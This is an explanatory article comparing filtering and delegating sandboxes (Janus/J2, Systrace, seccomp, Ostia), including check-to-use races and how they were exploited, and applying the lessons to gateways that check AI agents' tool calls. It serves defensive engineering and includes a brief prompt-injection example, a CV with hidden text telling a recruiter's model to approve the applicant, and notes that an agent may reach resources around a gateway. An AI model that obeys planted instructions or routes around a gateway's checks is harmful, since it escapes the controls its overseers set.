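# Filtering and delegating sandboxes, from Ostia to AI agent gateways that run tool calls

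## Two ways to control what an untrusted program does

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program that the computer's owner does not fully trust. The program may be malicious, or it may have a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. The sandbox lets the program run but limits which files it can open, which machines it can contact and which other programs it can interfere with.

A sandbox can control an untrusted program through filtering or delegation. In filtering, a monitor inspects each sensitive request and allows or denies it, and the program itself performs the operations the monitor allows. In delegation, the program cannot perform sensitive operations and has to ask a trusted component, the broker, which checks each request and performs the ones it allows. In *Ostia*, a 2004 paper from Stanford University, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum compared the two designs and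 argued for delegation. Developers who let AI models act on computers now face much the same choice.

MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives a typical case for a sandbox. A web browser opens a PostScript document in a separate viewer, ghostscript. PostScript allowed a file to contain commands that read and write other files or start programs, so a stranger who got someone to view a crafted document could run those commands on that person's machine. Ordinary Unix permissions offer little help because they protect users from one another, and the viewer runs with all the rights of the user who opened the document.

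### Processes, system calls and files

A running program is a process. The kernel, the central program of the operating system, provides services to all processes. *xv6* (2025), an MIT textbook by Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, explains that the kernel uses protection built into the processor to confine each process to its own memory. For anything beyond that memory, such as opening a file or starting another program, the process makes a system call, a request to the kernel. The processor switches to a higher privilege level, the kernel performs the service, and control returns to the process.

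A process that makes no system calls can compute but can hardly affect anything outside itself, so system calls are a convenient place for a sandbox to intervene. The application doesn't need to be rewritten, and the sandbox can ignore what happens in the program's memory, because a process that corrupts only its own memory harms nothing else.

Most of the difficulty comes from file names. A process asks for a file by its path name, such as `/home/ana/report.txt`, and the kernel has to find the file. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes how it does this. If the path begins with a slash, the kernel starts at the root of the file system; otherwise it starts in the process's current working directory. It then looks up each component of the path in turn. If a component is a symbolic link, an entry that stands for another path, the kernel follows it (up to 40 links for a single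 path on Linux). So the bare name `report.txt` can refer to different files for two processes, or for the same process a moment later.

When the kernel opens a file, it gives the process a descriptor, a small number that the process uses in later calls to read or write. According to Linux man-pages' *open(2)*, the descriptor still refers to the same open file even if the path is later deleted or changed to lead elsewhere. Garfinkel and colleagues take advantage of this by checking the calls that obtain descriptors, such as `open` for files and `socket` for network connections. They leave plain reads and writes unchecked, because checking them all would slow programs down. A sandboxed process starts with almost no descriptors, so access to nearly everything it can later read or write has been checked.

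The policy is the set of rules for that check, typically a file that lists what the program may use. A policy for the document viewer might let it read one folder but not write to any.

### Opening report.txt under each design

Suppose the policy lets the viewer read `report.txt`, and the viewer makes a system call to open it.

In a filtering sandbox, a tracing mechanism in the kernel catches the call, pauses the viewer and sends the request to the monitor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. The monitor must determine which file the name refers to, given the viewer's working directory and any links along the path. It checks the result against the policy and replies "allow" or "deny". If the reply is "deny", the viewer's call returns an error. Otherwise the viewer resumes and its original call continues. The kernel then resolves `report.txt`, opens the file without the monitor's involvement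 and returns a descriptor to the viewer.

In a delegating sandbox, the kernel blocks every direct `open` call from the viewer, even for files the policy permits. A small library inside the viewer's process instead turns the call into a message to the broker. If the policy permits the request, the broker makes its own `open` call. The kernel resolves the name for the broker and gives it a descriptor. Unix lets one process pass an open descriptor to another, so the broker passes the descriptor to the viewer, which then reads the file directly. Ostia, the sandbox that Garfinkel and colleagues built, works this way.

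| Step | Filtering | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to permit the request | Monitor | Broker |
| Turning the name into a file for the opening | Kernel, on the viewer's call | Kernel, on the broker's call |
| Performing the opening | Viewer, by its own system call | Broker, by its own system call |

The kernel opens the file in both designs, but they differ in whose call it carries out. This difference matters when something changes between the check and the opening. In the filtering sandbox, the monitor works out which file `report.txt` refers to, and then the kernel works it out again. If another process replaces `report.txt` in that interval with a symbolic link to Ana's private keys, the kernel opens the keys even though the monitor approved a harmless report. This is a check-to-use race, also called "time of check/time of use", or TOCTOU, in the security literature. Pausing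 the viewer does not prevent it, because a cooperating process can keep running. File names are one of several sources of such races.

Delegation alone does not remove the danger. As Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge, a broker that checked a name and then carelessly opened it would be vulnerable to the same swap. But the broker controls how it opens the file, so it can, for instance, set an option that makes the call fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. A monitor that can only allow or deny a call cannot change how the untrusted program wrote it.

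The two designs also rely on different code. The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for the policy to hold. It includes the kernel in both designs; filtering adds the tracing mechanism and the monitor, while delegation adds the broker and the code that blocks direct calls. With delegation, the library inside the viewer is not part of the trusted computing base, even though every legitimate request passes through that library. An attacker who takes over the viewer can rewrite the library but gains little, because the broker checks forged requests like any others and the kernel still blocks direct calls.

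### What a reliable check requires

The standard for judging such mechanisms is older than either design. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Systems at the time guarded against accidents, but the panel had to consider a legitimate user who writes programs to seize control of the machine.

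Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference by a program to data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. (In a delegating sandbox, the broker and the kernel's block together fill this role, so the term covers more than the "monitor" of a filtering sandbox.) Anderson set three requirements for any implementation. First, the system must always invoke the mechanism, a property security engineers also call complete mediation. Any programs that can skip the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Second, the mechanism must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can alter the check can make it approve anything. Third, it must be small enough to analyse and test completely; otherwise nobody has grounds to believe it works in every case.

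Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell HIS 635 and its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called the system's supervisor, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, so the check did not always apply. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the checking mechanism, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. It was not tamperproof either, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

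Anderson noted that while a supervisor works for a user's program, it is in effect an extension of that user. A broker likewise uses its own powers at the request of an untrusted program, so taking power away from the client both reduces the problem and moves it into the broker.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve, and MIT's notes give two examples of how a check can be missed. When a process crashes, the kernel can write a file of debugging data without an `open` call to check. Processes can also avoid the check on opening by passing descriptors to each other. Designers can handle both cases once they have thought of them, as Garfinkel and colleagues did. Even a delegating sandbox relies on somebody having listed all the system calls that the kernel must block.

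### AI agents, tool calls and gateways

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A model alone only produces output such as text, so without tools the user has to perform each step it suggests (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments, lets software perform the step instead. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the name is `get_weather`, the argument is the location New York, and the result is a line of text with the temperature. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises this exchange. A server offers tools, the model selects one, and the application around the model sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026)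 reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

An agent that reads email or web pages faces a new form of the document viewer's problem. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve them for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this and advises them to put more effort into conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read.

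Such safeguards can be placed in an agent gateway, which stands between the agent and its tools and checks the tool calls. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification requires every component to deny on error and every decision to be recorded. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the Center for Internet Security, states that a request from a model is not an authorisation, so the server or the gateway has to enforce the access rules.

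A gateway filters if it approves a call that the agent then carries out with its own passwords and network access. A gateway that holds the passwords and runs the tool itself is a broker, and the agent delegates the call to it. Not every tool call is delegated, even though a language model never opens a file itself, because an agent also includes the program around the model. That program may have a command line, a network connection or stored passwords, and the agent may be able to use any of these to reach the same file or account without going through the gateway.

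The sources use "agent", "client" and "delegation" in conflicting senses, so each has a single meaning from here on. An agent is always an AI agent, and the trusted component that performs operations, which Garfinkel and colleagues call an "agent", is a broker. The client is the untrusted program or AI agent whose requests the sandbox or gateway controls, whereas in MCP a "client" is the connector in the application that talks to a server. Delegation means handing an operation over to the broker so that the client can no longer perform it. In discussions of access rights, the word commonly means passing on a user's permissions, and when CIS warns against delegating authorisation to a model, it means leaving the decision about access to the model.

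Ostia could make the kernel refuse the client's direct calls. The builder of an agent gateway may be unable to do this on the machine where the agent runs, and the agent's operations range from opening files to sending email and changing records in remote databases. When a gateway runs tool calls for an AI agent, which of delegation's security advantages does it have, and under what conditions? Which harms can neither filtering nor delegation prevent?

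## Filtering: approving a call that the program makes itself

J2 (Janus version 2) is a typical filtering sandbox and is unusually well documented. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes its developers made over several redesigns. The original Janus of 1996 relied on Unix debugging interfaces, which proved a poor defence against hostile programs. J2 instead has its own kernel module, which is code that an administrator loads into the running kernel. The module intercepts system calls so that the monitor can allow or deny them.

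To start a program, the monitor reads the policy and creates a child process. It attaches itself to the child through the module and lists the calls it will approve or deny. The child loads the untrusted program only after these steps. If that program starts more processes, the module holds each one until the monitor has attached to it. If the monitor's link to a process closes, for example because the monitor has crashed, the module kills the process.

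### One call through J2

Suppose the document viewer asks to open `report.txt`.

1. The call enters the kernel. Because `open` is on the monitor's list, a hook at the entry point passes control to J2's module.
2. The module puts the viewer to sleep until the monitor has answered.
3. The module copies the text `report.txt` from the viewer's memory into a buffer in the kernel. It also resolves the name, following any links, to a full path such as `/home/ana/report.txt`.
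4. The monitor learns that a call is waiting, reads the type of call and the copied arguments, and compares them with the policy.
5. If the monitor answers "allow", the viewer wakes and the kernel continues with the viewer's own call, taking the path from the copy. If the answer is "deny", the call returns an error.

The kernel resolves the name because the monitor used to do it incorrectly. Two processes can have different root directories, and on Linux the path `/proc/self` leads each process to information about itself. The same path can therefore lead the monitor and the viewer to different places. Calling the kernel's own code on the viewer's behalf fixed this and removed several hundred lines from the monitor.

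Garfinkel reports a similar mistake with network connections. The monitor kept its own record of each descriptor's connection type, but the record didn't account for a call that reassigns descriptor numbers. A program could use that call to make the record wrong and get a forbidden type of connection approved. Experienced Unix programmers wrote the code, and nobody noticed the error for several years. The fix was to have the monitor get the connection type from the kernel each time.

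### Why an approval can go stale

The monitor approves a description of an operation, such as a name or a number. The kernel performs the operation a moment later, on whatever the description refers to by then. The viewer sleeps in the meantime, but other programs keep running and can change things the viewer's request depends on. Garfinkel and colleagues sort these things by what shares them: the threads of one process, several processes, or everything on the machine.

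Threads are parts of a single process that run at the same time and share its memory, descriptors and working directory. For example, one thread in a mail program might ask to change a setting on descriptor 7, its connection to the mail server. After the monitor approves the change but before the kernel makes it, another thread closes that connection and opens one to a calendar server, and the new connection happens to get the number 7. The kernel then changes the setting on the calendar connection instead.

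Separate processes can also share a region of memory. Two programs that handle daily logs might keep the current log's name there. One tries to open `monday.log` just before midnight, and at midnight the other overwrites the name with `tuesday.log`. If the monitor reads the name before the change and the kernel reads it after, the monitor approves `monday.log` but the kernel opens `tuesday.log`.

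All processes share the file system, and swapping `report.txt` for a link was a race of this kind. A harmless version would be a link named `latest` that points to Monday's report until a nightly job changes it to point to Tuesday's.

These accidents are rare and do no damage, but an attacker who controls one of the programs involved can try to cause them on purpose.

### Which races J2 closed

J2 dealt with shared memory by copying the arguments into a kernel buffer that no untrusted process can alter. The monitor and the kernel both read this copy. The copying code makes up about a quarter of the module. Copying also created a risk, because the kernel normally takes such arguments only from the calling program's memory, and J2 had to let it take them from kernel memory too. If the module failed to redirect a pointer, the untrusted program might gain access to the kernel's data. The developers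 reduced this risk by listing the argument types of each call in one table, which is easier to audit than separate code for every call.

An earlier version of Janus put the copies in a read-only area of the program's own memory. This took less kernel code, but the monitor had to guard every call that could change the area's protection. The developers gave up this design because they doubted they could guard the area well enough, and because it reduced performance.

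Copying does not protect the mail program, because the number 7 never changes. Garfinkel and colleagues saw no simple way for a filtering sandbox to fix races over descriptors and working directories. Garfinkel had suggested that a kernel module could lock this information during a call, though the effect on speed was unknown. J2 does not allow multithreaded programs to run, which was tolerable in 2003, when relatively few Linux programs used threads.

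J2 closed one file system race but left another open. A path that begins with `..` starts from the parent of the working directory, so it leads somewhere else if another process moves that directory. J2 avoids this by giving the kernel the full path from step 3. However, any part of that path, such as `/home/ana/report.txt`, may have become a symbolic link by the time the kernel opens it. The protected copy keeps the text of the path from changing but doesn't control where the path leads. Resolving the path again, however many times, only produces another path with the same weakness.

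Garfinkel goes through three attempts to close this gap with prohibitions:

- A ban on creating links to off-limits files leaves older links in place, as well as links that other programs create.
- A ban on creating or renaming any link still lets a program rename a directory that contains one.
- A refusal to open links, using the option that Linux offers for this, covers only the last part of a path.

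Garfinkel concluded that prohibitions alone do not seem able to solve the problem in general.

Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, nevertheless reported a solution in Systrace, a filtering sandbox much like J2. Systrace resolves the path completely and gives the kernel the result in a buffer that the program cannot write to. It then makes the kernel refuse to follow any link during the call, since a fully resolved path should contain none. A year later, Garfinkel and colleagues wrote that they knew of no filtering sandbox with a working solution, because a link can still be added to a path after it is resolved. That objection does not apply to Systrace, where the call fails if this happens. But the design requires the kernel to resolve the path under a special rule, which is much more than allowing or denying a call. Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities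 in System Call Wrappers* (2007), did, however, bypass Systrace's protection of arguments in memory, as well as two similar systems.

A check deeper inside the kernel can avoid the gap. *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) describes a FreeBSD framework in which the kernel has already found the file when it consults the policy about a write, and keeps the file locked until the write is done. A filter at the entry to the kernel has only the file's name to check. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) shows that races over path names still occur in the software that sets up containers, because the kernel has no information about which object that software checked.

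### Policies that need more than "allow" or "deny"

Some useful policies need a response other than allowing or denying a call. When a program tries to open the system's password file, for example, a sandbox might give it a harmless copy instead of an error. This means rewriting the path in the program's call while the program is paused, which requires kernel support. Changing a call's result or running a single call with different privileges also requires it. Garfinkel and colleagues observe that filtering sandboxes gained these abilities one at a time, each through its own addition to the kernel.

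Systrace shows the benefit and the risk of filtering in the kernel. The network tool `ping` needs administrator rights only to create a special kind of network socket, but Unix traditionally ran the whole program with those rights. Under Systrace, `ping` starts without them. The kernel raises its privileges just before that one call and lowers them directly afterwards, so an attacker who takes over `ping` gains very little. But a bug in kernel code can expose the entire machine, whereas a bug in the monitor generally defeats only the sandbox.

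The same pattern has returned with seccomp, the filter that Linux now provides. Seccomp runs a small filter program inside the kernel at each system call, and this program keeps no state between calls. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of container launchers, which install the filter before calling `exec` to start the program inside the container. Ideally the filter would allow `exec` only once, but it cannot record that the call has already happened, so in practice it allows `exec` for as long as the container runs.

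Jia and colleagues built filters that can count calls and limit their rate. The filters can also check file names, after the kernel has copied the name into protected memory or blocked changes to it, much as J2 did. They required new kernel functions, and the Linux developers never adopted the change, according to *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026).

Even denying a call can do harm. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD services that start with administrator rights, make a system call to drop those rights, and never check whether it succeeded. If a sandbox denies that call, the service keeps running with full rights, so Garfinkel advises allowing such calls or stopping the program.

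A filter can also miss access that a program obtains through another process. For example, a Unix system may run a lookup service that reads the file listing user accounts and answers queries about it over a local connection. If a policy forbids opening that file but permits the connection by oversight, the program can get account information from the service without making a call that the monitor would deny.

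### What filtering does well

Many decisions do not depend on anything that can change after the check. Except for file and network calls, J2's policy generally allows or denies sensitive calls regardless of their arguments. Banning a call leaves no gap to exploit, because the call never runs.

A filter can also safely check plain numbers. A program passes them in the processor's registers, and the kernel copies them as soon as the call begins, so another thread cannot ordinarily change them. A rule that permits one type of network socket and forbids another can therefore rely on the number that stands for the type. A descriptor is also a number, but what it refers to can change, as in the mail program. Watson's survey is consistent with this distinction, since it found no such races in checks that used only the call's number.

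A seccomp filter receives a system call's number and argument values but may not follow a pointer into the program's memory, so it cannot read a file name. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* gives this restriction as the reason that seccomp users are not vulnerable to check-to-use races. The restriction also means that a filter cannot distinguish a call that opens `report.txt` from one that opens Ana's private keys. The documentation says, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox," and recommends seccomp as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

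Bans are still useful within that limit. Every call that a program can make exposes some kernel code to attack, and most programs need only a fraction of the calls. Provos examined policies for about 250 applications at a company that rents out Unix accounts. On average, a policy permitted 71 of the several hundred calls that a Unix system usually offers. Rossi and colleagues checked whether filters for nine server programs blocked 17 calls that are common in attack code. One fixed filter per program blocked 55.9% of the combinations of program and call. A server needs some calls only while it starts up, so a tighter filter for when it is answering requests blocked 72.8%.

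Filtering also barely changes how permitted calls behave. The program makes each call itself, under its own user identity and in its own working directory, so the monitor does not have to reproduce these conditions. Calls that the monitor does not intercept run as they would outside the sandbox.

The cost depends on where the decision takes place. Rossi and colleagues timed a trivial system call on Linux:

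| Who decides | Average time per call |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no filter) | 166 nanoseconds |
| Seccomp filter inside the kernel | 217 nanoseconds |
| Monitor process outside the kernel | 5,167 nanoseconds |

Real programs spend most of their time on other work, so the delay from an in-kernel filter can be hard to notice. For the web server Nginx, the 90th-percentile response time rose from 7.407 to 7.414 milliseconds. The delay can be much larger if a monitor process has to approve every call. When Jia and colleagues sent every call to one, average response times across six servers rose by between 48% and 188%. J2 avoids much of that delay by not sending reads and writes to its monitor, but it must still wake the monitor whenever a program opens a file. A filter that checks file names therefore loses both seccomp's speed on those calls and its immunity to races.

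## How Ostia performs operations for the program

J2's prohibitions never made file names safe. A careful program can open a file without risking a race, however, and a sandbox could rely on its checks if every program did so. Garfinkel also described three ways to force programs to open files safely. The sandbox could make a paused program run a safe sequence of calls, replace the system library through which the program opens files, or bar the program from the file system and have a trusted process open files for it. Early experiments with a trusted process were promising, and Garfinkel noted that this arrangement would also end the races over arguments in shared memory. A year later, in February 2004, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum presented Ostia.

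### The module, the library and the broker

Ostia consists of a kernel module, an emulation library and one broker for each client process. The kernel module blocks a fixed set of system calls, namely all those that would give the client direct access to a sensitive resource such as a file or network connection. The module never consults the policy, so it does not have to resolve names or decide case by case, which could lead to errors. When an administrator runs Ostia with full rights, the client also gets an empty directory as the root of its file system, so there would be no files to open even if an `open` call got past the module.

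Hardly any program would run with the module alone, because ordinary programs depend on the calls it refuses. An emulation library in the client's own memory handles these calls instead. When the client makes a blocked call, the module diverts control to a handler in the library, and the handler turns the call into a message to the broker. Going through the kernel each time is slow, so the handler also examines the machine instructions that made the call. If they have the expected form, it overwrites them with a jump to itself, and later calls from the same place in the program go straight to the library. An earlier version of the system redirected calls by replacing shared libraries. Garfinkel and colleagues mention it to show that delegation does not depend on one method of redirection.

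The broker is an ordinary process outside the sandbox. It reads the policy, starts the client and waits for requests. A policy line such as `path-allow read /home/ana/report.txt` permits reading one file, and `net-allow outgoing tcp 192.0.2.10 80` permits connections to one port on one machine. Separate permissions cover writing, deleting and executing files. J2 uses the same policy format, so differences in policy language don't affect the comparison between the two sandboxes.

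The library has to be in place before any of the program's own code runs, and even before the system component that loads shared libraries, since that component opens files too. Ostia therefore starts its own loader first, which registers the handler with the kernel module, puts the program into memory and hands over control. The same thing happens whenever a client starts another program. A hostile client could skip the loader, but the new program's blocked calls would then fail.

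### From the request to the descriptor

When the document viewer asks to open `report.txt`, Ostia handles the request as follows.

1. The viewer calls `open`. The kernel module refuses to perform the call and diverts it to the library.
2. The library writes the type of call, the name and the options into a message. It sends the message over a Unix domain socket, a connection between processes on the same machine.
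3. The broker receives the message in its own memory. It takes on the viewer's working directory and user identity, so that `report.txt` leads it to the same file as it would have led the viewer.
4. The broker checks the request against the policy. If the policy forbids it, the broker sends back an error code. Otherwise it opens the file with calls of its own.
5. The broker sends the open descriptor back through the socket.
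6. The library returns the descriptor to the viewer as if `open` had succeeded in the normal way.

The fifth step relies on the ability of these sockets to pass file descriptors between processes. Kerrisk notes in *unix.7*, the Linux manual page on these sockets, that "passing a file descriptor" is a loose description, because the socket passes a reference to the open file. The receiver usually gets a different number for it. The same open file might be descriptor 12 in the broker and descriptor 4 in the viewer. Sending only the number 12 would not work, since a descriptor number only has a meaning within the process that holds it. For the same reason, the viewer can't gain access to a file by guessing numbers.

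From then on the viewer reads the file with ordinary `read` calls, which the kernel module does not block. The broker made its decision when it handed over the descriptor, and the viewer cannot write to a file that the broker opened only for reading. This route is faster, but the broker cannot see when the viewer reads or how much. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a sandbox for AI coding agents that instead sends every read and write through the broker, because its policy has to take account of reads from sensitive files.

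### Which calls go to the broker

Ostia delegates any operation that refers to a resource by name, such as a file by its path or a machine by its address. The client performs most operations on existing descriptors itself. The main exception is a call that changes the properties of the resource a descriptor refers to, such as one that binds a network socket to a port.

| Kind of call | Examples | How Ostia handles it |
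|---|---|---|
| Obtains a new descriptor | `open`, `socket` | Broker performs it and passes the descriptor |
| Acts on a name without returning a descriptor | `rename`, `mkdir`, `chmod` | Broker performs it and returns the result code |
| Changes the object behind a descriptor | `bind`, `ioctl` | Client passes the descriptor to the broker, which inspects and changes the object |
| Reads or changes the client's identity or directory | `getuid`, `setuid`, `chdir` | Broker consults or updates its own record |
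| Sends a signal to a process | `kill` | Broker sends it if the target is in the same sandbox |
| Uses, copies or closes a descriptor | `read`, `write`, `dup2`, `close` | Client performs it directly |
| Asks for harmless information | `getpid`, `gettimeofday` | Client performs it directly |

Ostia bans some other sensitive calls and provides no substitute for them. The client cannot carry out delegated calls by itself either, and the only difference is that the library and the broker offer a replacement for those.

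Ostia's handling of calls like `bind` and `ioctl` removes a race that J2 could not fix. In the mail program example, one thread makes a call to change a setting on descriptor 7, and another thread makes 7 refer to the calendar connection before the kernel acts. Under Ostia, the client passes the descriptor itself to the broker, which then holds its own reference to the mail connection. The broker uses that reference both to get the connection's type from the kernel and to change the setting, so it still acts on the mail connection if another thread reuses the number 7. The broker also doesn't need a record of connection types like the one that misled J2's monitor for years.

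Under Ostia's policy, a client may call `sendmsg` and `recvmsg` directly only on the socket that connects it to its own broker. Otherwise, two clients could use these calls to pass descriptors to each other and bypass the check on opening them.

Delegation does not stop a program from gaining access through another process, such as the lookup service for user accounts. If the policy permits a connection to that process, the broker makes it, so only a better policy can prevent this access.

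### Client state that the broker has to reproduce

A broker's calls would normally run under its own working directory and identity. To produce the result the client would get by making the call itself, the broker has to reproduce every property of the client that affects the operation. For file operations, these are mainly the working directory, the user and group identities, and the mask that limits the permissions of newly created files.

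Ostia's broker keeps a record of these properties. When the viewer calls `chdir` to change directory, the broker updates its record and applies the new directory before interpreting the next file name. Keeping this record goes against a lesson Garfinkel had drawn from J2, to avoid copying the operating system's state because the copies can become wrong.

A mistake has different effects in the two designs, though. When J2's record was wrong, the monitor approved one operation and the kernel performed another. If Ostia's broker has the wrong working directory, it looks for `report.txt` in the wrong folder, but it checks and opens the same file. The viewer may get the wrong file, but only one that the policy permits. A mistake about identity could do more damage. If the broker wrongly treated the client as an administrator, it would open files with an administrator's rights, and only the policy's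 list of paths would limit which ones.

**User identity.** The client process runs without any privilege, whatever identity it appears to have. The broker keeps a record of that apparent identity. When the client calls `setuid` to change its user or `getuid` to ask who it is, the broker imitates Unix by updating the record or answering from it. When the broker opens a file, it takes on the recorded identity, so the kernel's ordinary permission checks apply as well as the policy. Earlier research had warned that Unix's rules for changing identity are easy to get wrong, but Garfinkel and colleagues report little trouble with them, partly because they took most of the code that implements them from the Linux kernel.

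This arrangement also limits the damage if a client escapes from the sandbox, since the escaped process has no special rights. The broker holds all the privileges, which makes it a more valuable target.

**New processes.** A Unix process creates another by calling `fork`, which copies the caller. When a client does this, the library first notifies the broker. The broker forks a second broker and sends the client a descriptor for a socket connected to the new broker. The library then lets the real `fork` go ahead. Both copies of the client now hold both sockets, so each closes the one it does not need.

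Ostia gives each process its own broker because a shared one could get stuck. Suppose one client sends data to another, and both go through a single broker that handles one request at a time. If the receiver's request comes first, the broker waits for the data. The sender can't send it, because its request is waiting for the same broker. Both programs would wait forever, even though they work correctly outside the sandbox. A filtering monitor avoids this problem because it only allows or denies each call, and the client then makes the call and does any waiting itself.

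**Threads.** The threads of a process share a working directory, but each thread has its own broker, so when one thread changes directory, the change has to reach the other brokers. Each broker checks between requests whether another has recorded a new directory. The brokers can't share a single working directory because each changes directory while it checks a path, and they would have to take turns. The threads also share one table of descriptors, so each needs a separate socket to its broker, and the kernel module helps the library track which socket belongs to which thread.

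As a result, Ostia can run multithreaded programs, which J2 does not allow. Both designs need extra code to support threads. A filtering sandbox needs it to prevent races caused by shared state, while a delegating sandbox needs it to share the state that the program expects its threads to have in common. If the developers of a delegating sandbox forget a piece of that state, the program will probably misbehave, whereas a similar oversight in a filter can let an attacker bypass the policy.

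**Starting another program.** The call `execve` replaces the program in the calling process with another. The broker can't make this call for the client, because that would replace the broker's own program. Ostia can't leave the call to the client either, because it takes a file name. The kernel module therefore adds a call, `fexecve`, which takes a descriptor instead of a name. The client gets the descriptor through the broker and then calls `fexecve` itself.

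### Races that disappear and races that the broker must avoid

Garfinkel and colleagues write that "Delegation alone does not prevent all races." It does remove races over state that now belongs to the broker. In the example of the two programs that keep the name of the current log in shared memory, Ostia's library sends the name to the broker in a message, and the broker uses the text it received for both the check and the opening. If the name changes from `monday.log` to `tuesday.log` before the library sends it, the broker checks `tuesday.log`, and any later change has no effect on the request. J2 needed special copying code in the kernel for this protection, which Ostia gets from an ordinary message between processes.

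Watson, whose attacks defeated three other sandboxes in 2007, also regarded message passing as a remedy. It gives the component that checks a request the same values as the component that performs it. He named Ostia and a similar system, Plash, as designs that avoid races over copied arguments. But he warned that whatever the values in a message refer to can still change.

Other processes can change the file system while the broker is opening a file, so the broker needs a method that is safe even if they interfere. Garfinkel had described a suitable method in 2003 that follows the path one component at a time. For `/home/ana/report.txt`, a broker would start at the root and look at `home`. If `home` is a symbolic link, the broker reads the link's target itself and checks where it leads. If `home` is a directory, the broker makes it its own working directory and continues with `ana`.

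This works because a working directory is a reference to the directory itself. No other process can change the broker's working directory, so swapping names higher up the path has no effect once the broker has passed them. The broker must still check at each step that it entered the directory it examined, since an attacker could put a link there just before it enters. For the file at the end of the path, the broker can use the option that makes `open` fail on a link.

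So the broker can replace the viewer's single call with a dozen smaller ones. Garfinkel and colleagues compare the broker to a proxy that puts requests into a standard form with a predictable result.

Linux now offers a simpler way to do this. The `openat2` call, available since Linux 5.6, is mainly for trusted programs that have to open paths from untrusted sources, according to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. One option makes the call fail if any component of the path is a symbolic link, while the older option covered only the last component. Another makes it fail if the path leads outside a chosen directory. If a change during the call means the kernel can't confirm that the path stayed inside, the call returns an error and the broker can try again. The kernel finds the file and enforces the restriction in one operation, so the broker no longer has to walk the path itself. MIT's notes also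 name `openat2` as the recent remedy for links in the middle of a path.

The new options need care too. Symbolic links are so common that refusing all of them can break working programs, for instance after a system update replaces a directory with a link. FreeBSD's first option for confining a path to a directory had a bug that made it insecure, and FreeBSD later replaced it. A seccomp filter also can't require a client to use these options, because `openat2` takes them from a structure in the client's memory, which the filter can't read.

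Like `open`, calls such as `rename` and `chmod` act on names, and the broker has to protect each of them against the same kind of interference. If it protects `open` but not `rename`, a race remains. Garfinkel and colleagues say that the right method sometimes depends on the operating system, and they refer readers to a textbook for the details.

### How much code has to be correct

Garfinkel and colleagues counted the lines of code in both sandboxes. The totals for trusted code below are sums of their rounded figures. These totals exclude the Linux kernel, a few lines of assembly language, and 1,000 lines in J2 that only print system calls for debugging.

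| Component | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel module | 1,400 | 200 |
| Policy engine | 1,400 | 700 |
| Rest of the monitor or broker | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Total trusted code | 4,400 | 3,400 |
| Emulation library, not trusted | none | 1,000 |

Outside the kernel, the two sandboxes need about the same amount of trusted code. Ostia needs less in its kernel module, where a bug can expose the whole machine. The developers spent many weeks on J2's module and a few days on Ostia's. They see 1,400 lines of kernel code as a reason to worry because researchers found significant vulnerabilities in Linux's standard tracing interface in two successive generations of the kernel, even though it had fewer than 300 lines and experienced kernel developers maintained it.

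The module also stays small when a policy requires more than allowing or refusing an operation. The broker can give a program a harmless copy of the password file by opening the copy and returning its descriptor. It can send a program's network traffic through a firewall by setting up a suitable connection and returning that.

Ostia's policy engine is half the size of J2's because the untrusted library does part of the work. For example, the Unix call `truncate` shortens a file that the program identifies by name. The library instead opens the file, shortens it through the descriptor, and closes it, so the broker needs no code for `truncate`. An attacker who rewrites the library to skip these steps gains nothing, because shortening the file still requires a descriptor that the broker agreed to open for writing.

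Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge that line counts are weak evidence of security. The original Janus had fewer than 3,000 lines outside the kernel and was full of security problems. Their stronger argument is that whole classes of race cannot occur when the broker performs the operation. They support it by explaining how Ostia's design deals with each known kind of race, but they report no attempt to break into Ostia. Watson tested his attacks on GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, and judged Ostia only by its structure.

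Years passed between the first filtering sandbox and a thorough account of its races, and Garfinkel and colleagues say they may still be overlooking some. The same caution should apply to a new design that had received far less scrutiny.

The evidence that Ostia could run ordinary software is better. Its developers used it with 20 named programs, including the web server Apache, the editor Emacs and the document viewer ghostscript, without modifying or recompiling them. This shows that its imitation of Unix was good enough for programs that behave normally, but a hostile program would try to trigger the unusual cases in which the imitation fails.

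Jana, Porter and Shmatikov (2011), in *TxBox*, see this as the weak point of delegation. They agree that Ostia and Plash solve the problems of races and incorrect copies of kernel state. But they argue that the Unix interface is inherently hard to imitate, partly because it lacks descriptor-based versions of some operations, and that delegating sandboxes are therefore prone to subtle security bugs. TxBox instead runs the untrusted program inside a transaction, so the kernel can check the program's effects before they become permanent and undo them if they break the policy. This avoids imitating the interface but, they say, requires more changes to the kernel than delegation does. Their criticism is plausible because much of Ostia's broker exists to reproduce the client's state, but they developed a competing design.

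### What delegation costs in time

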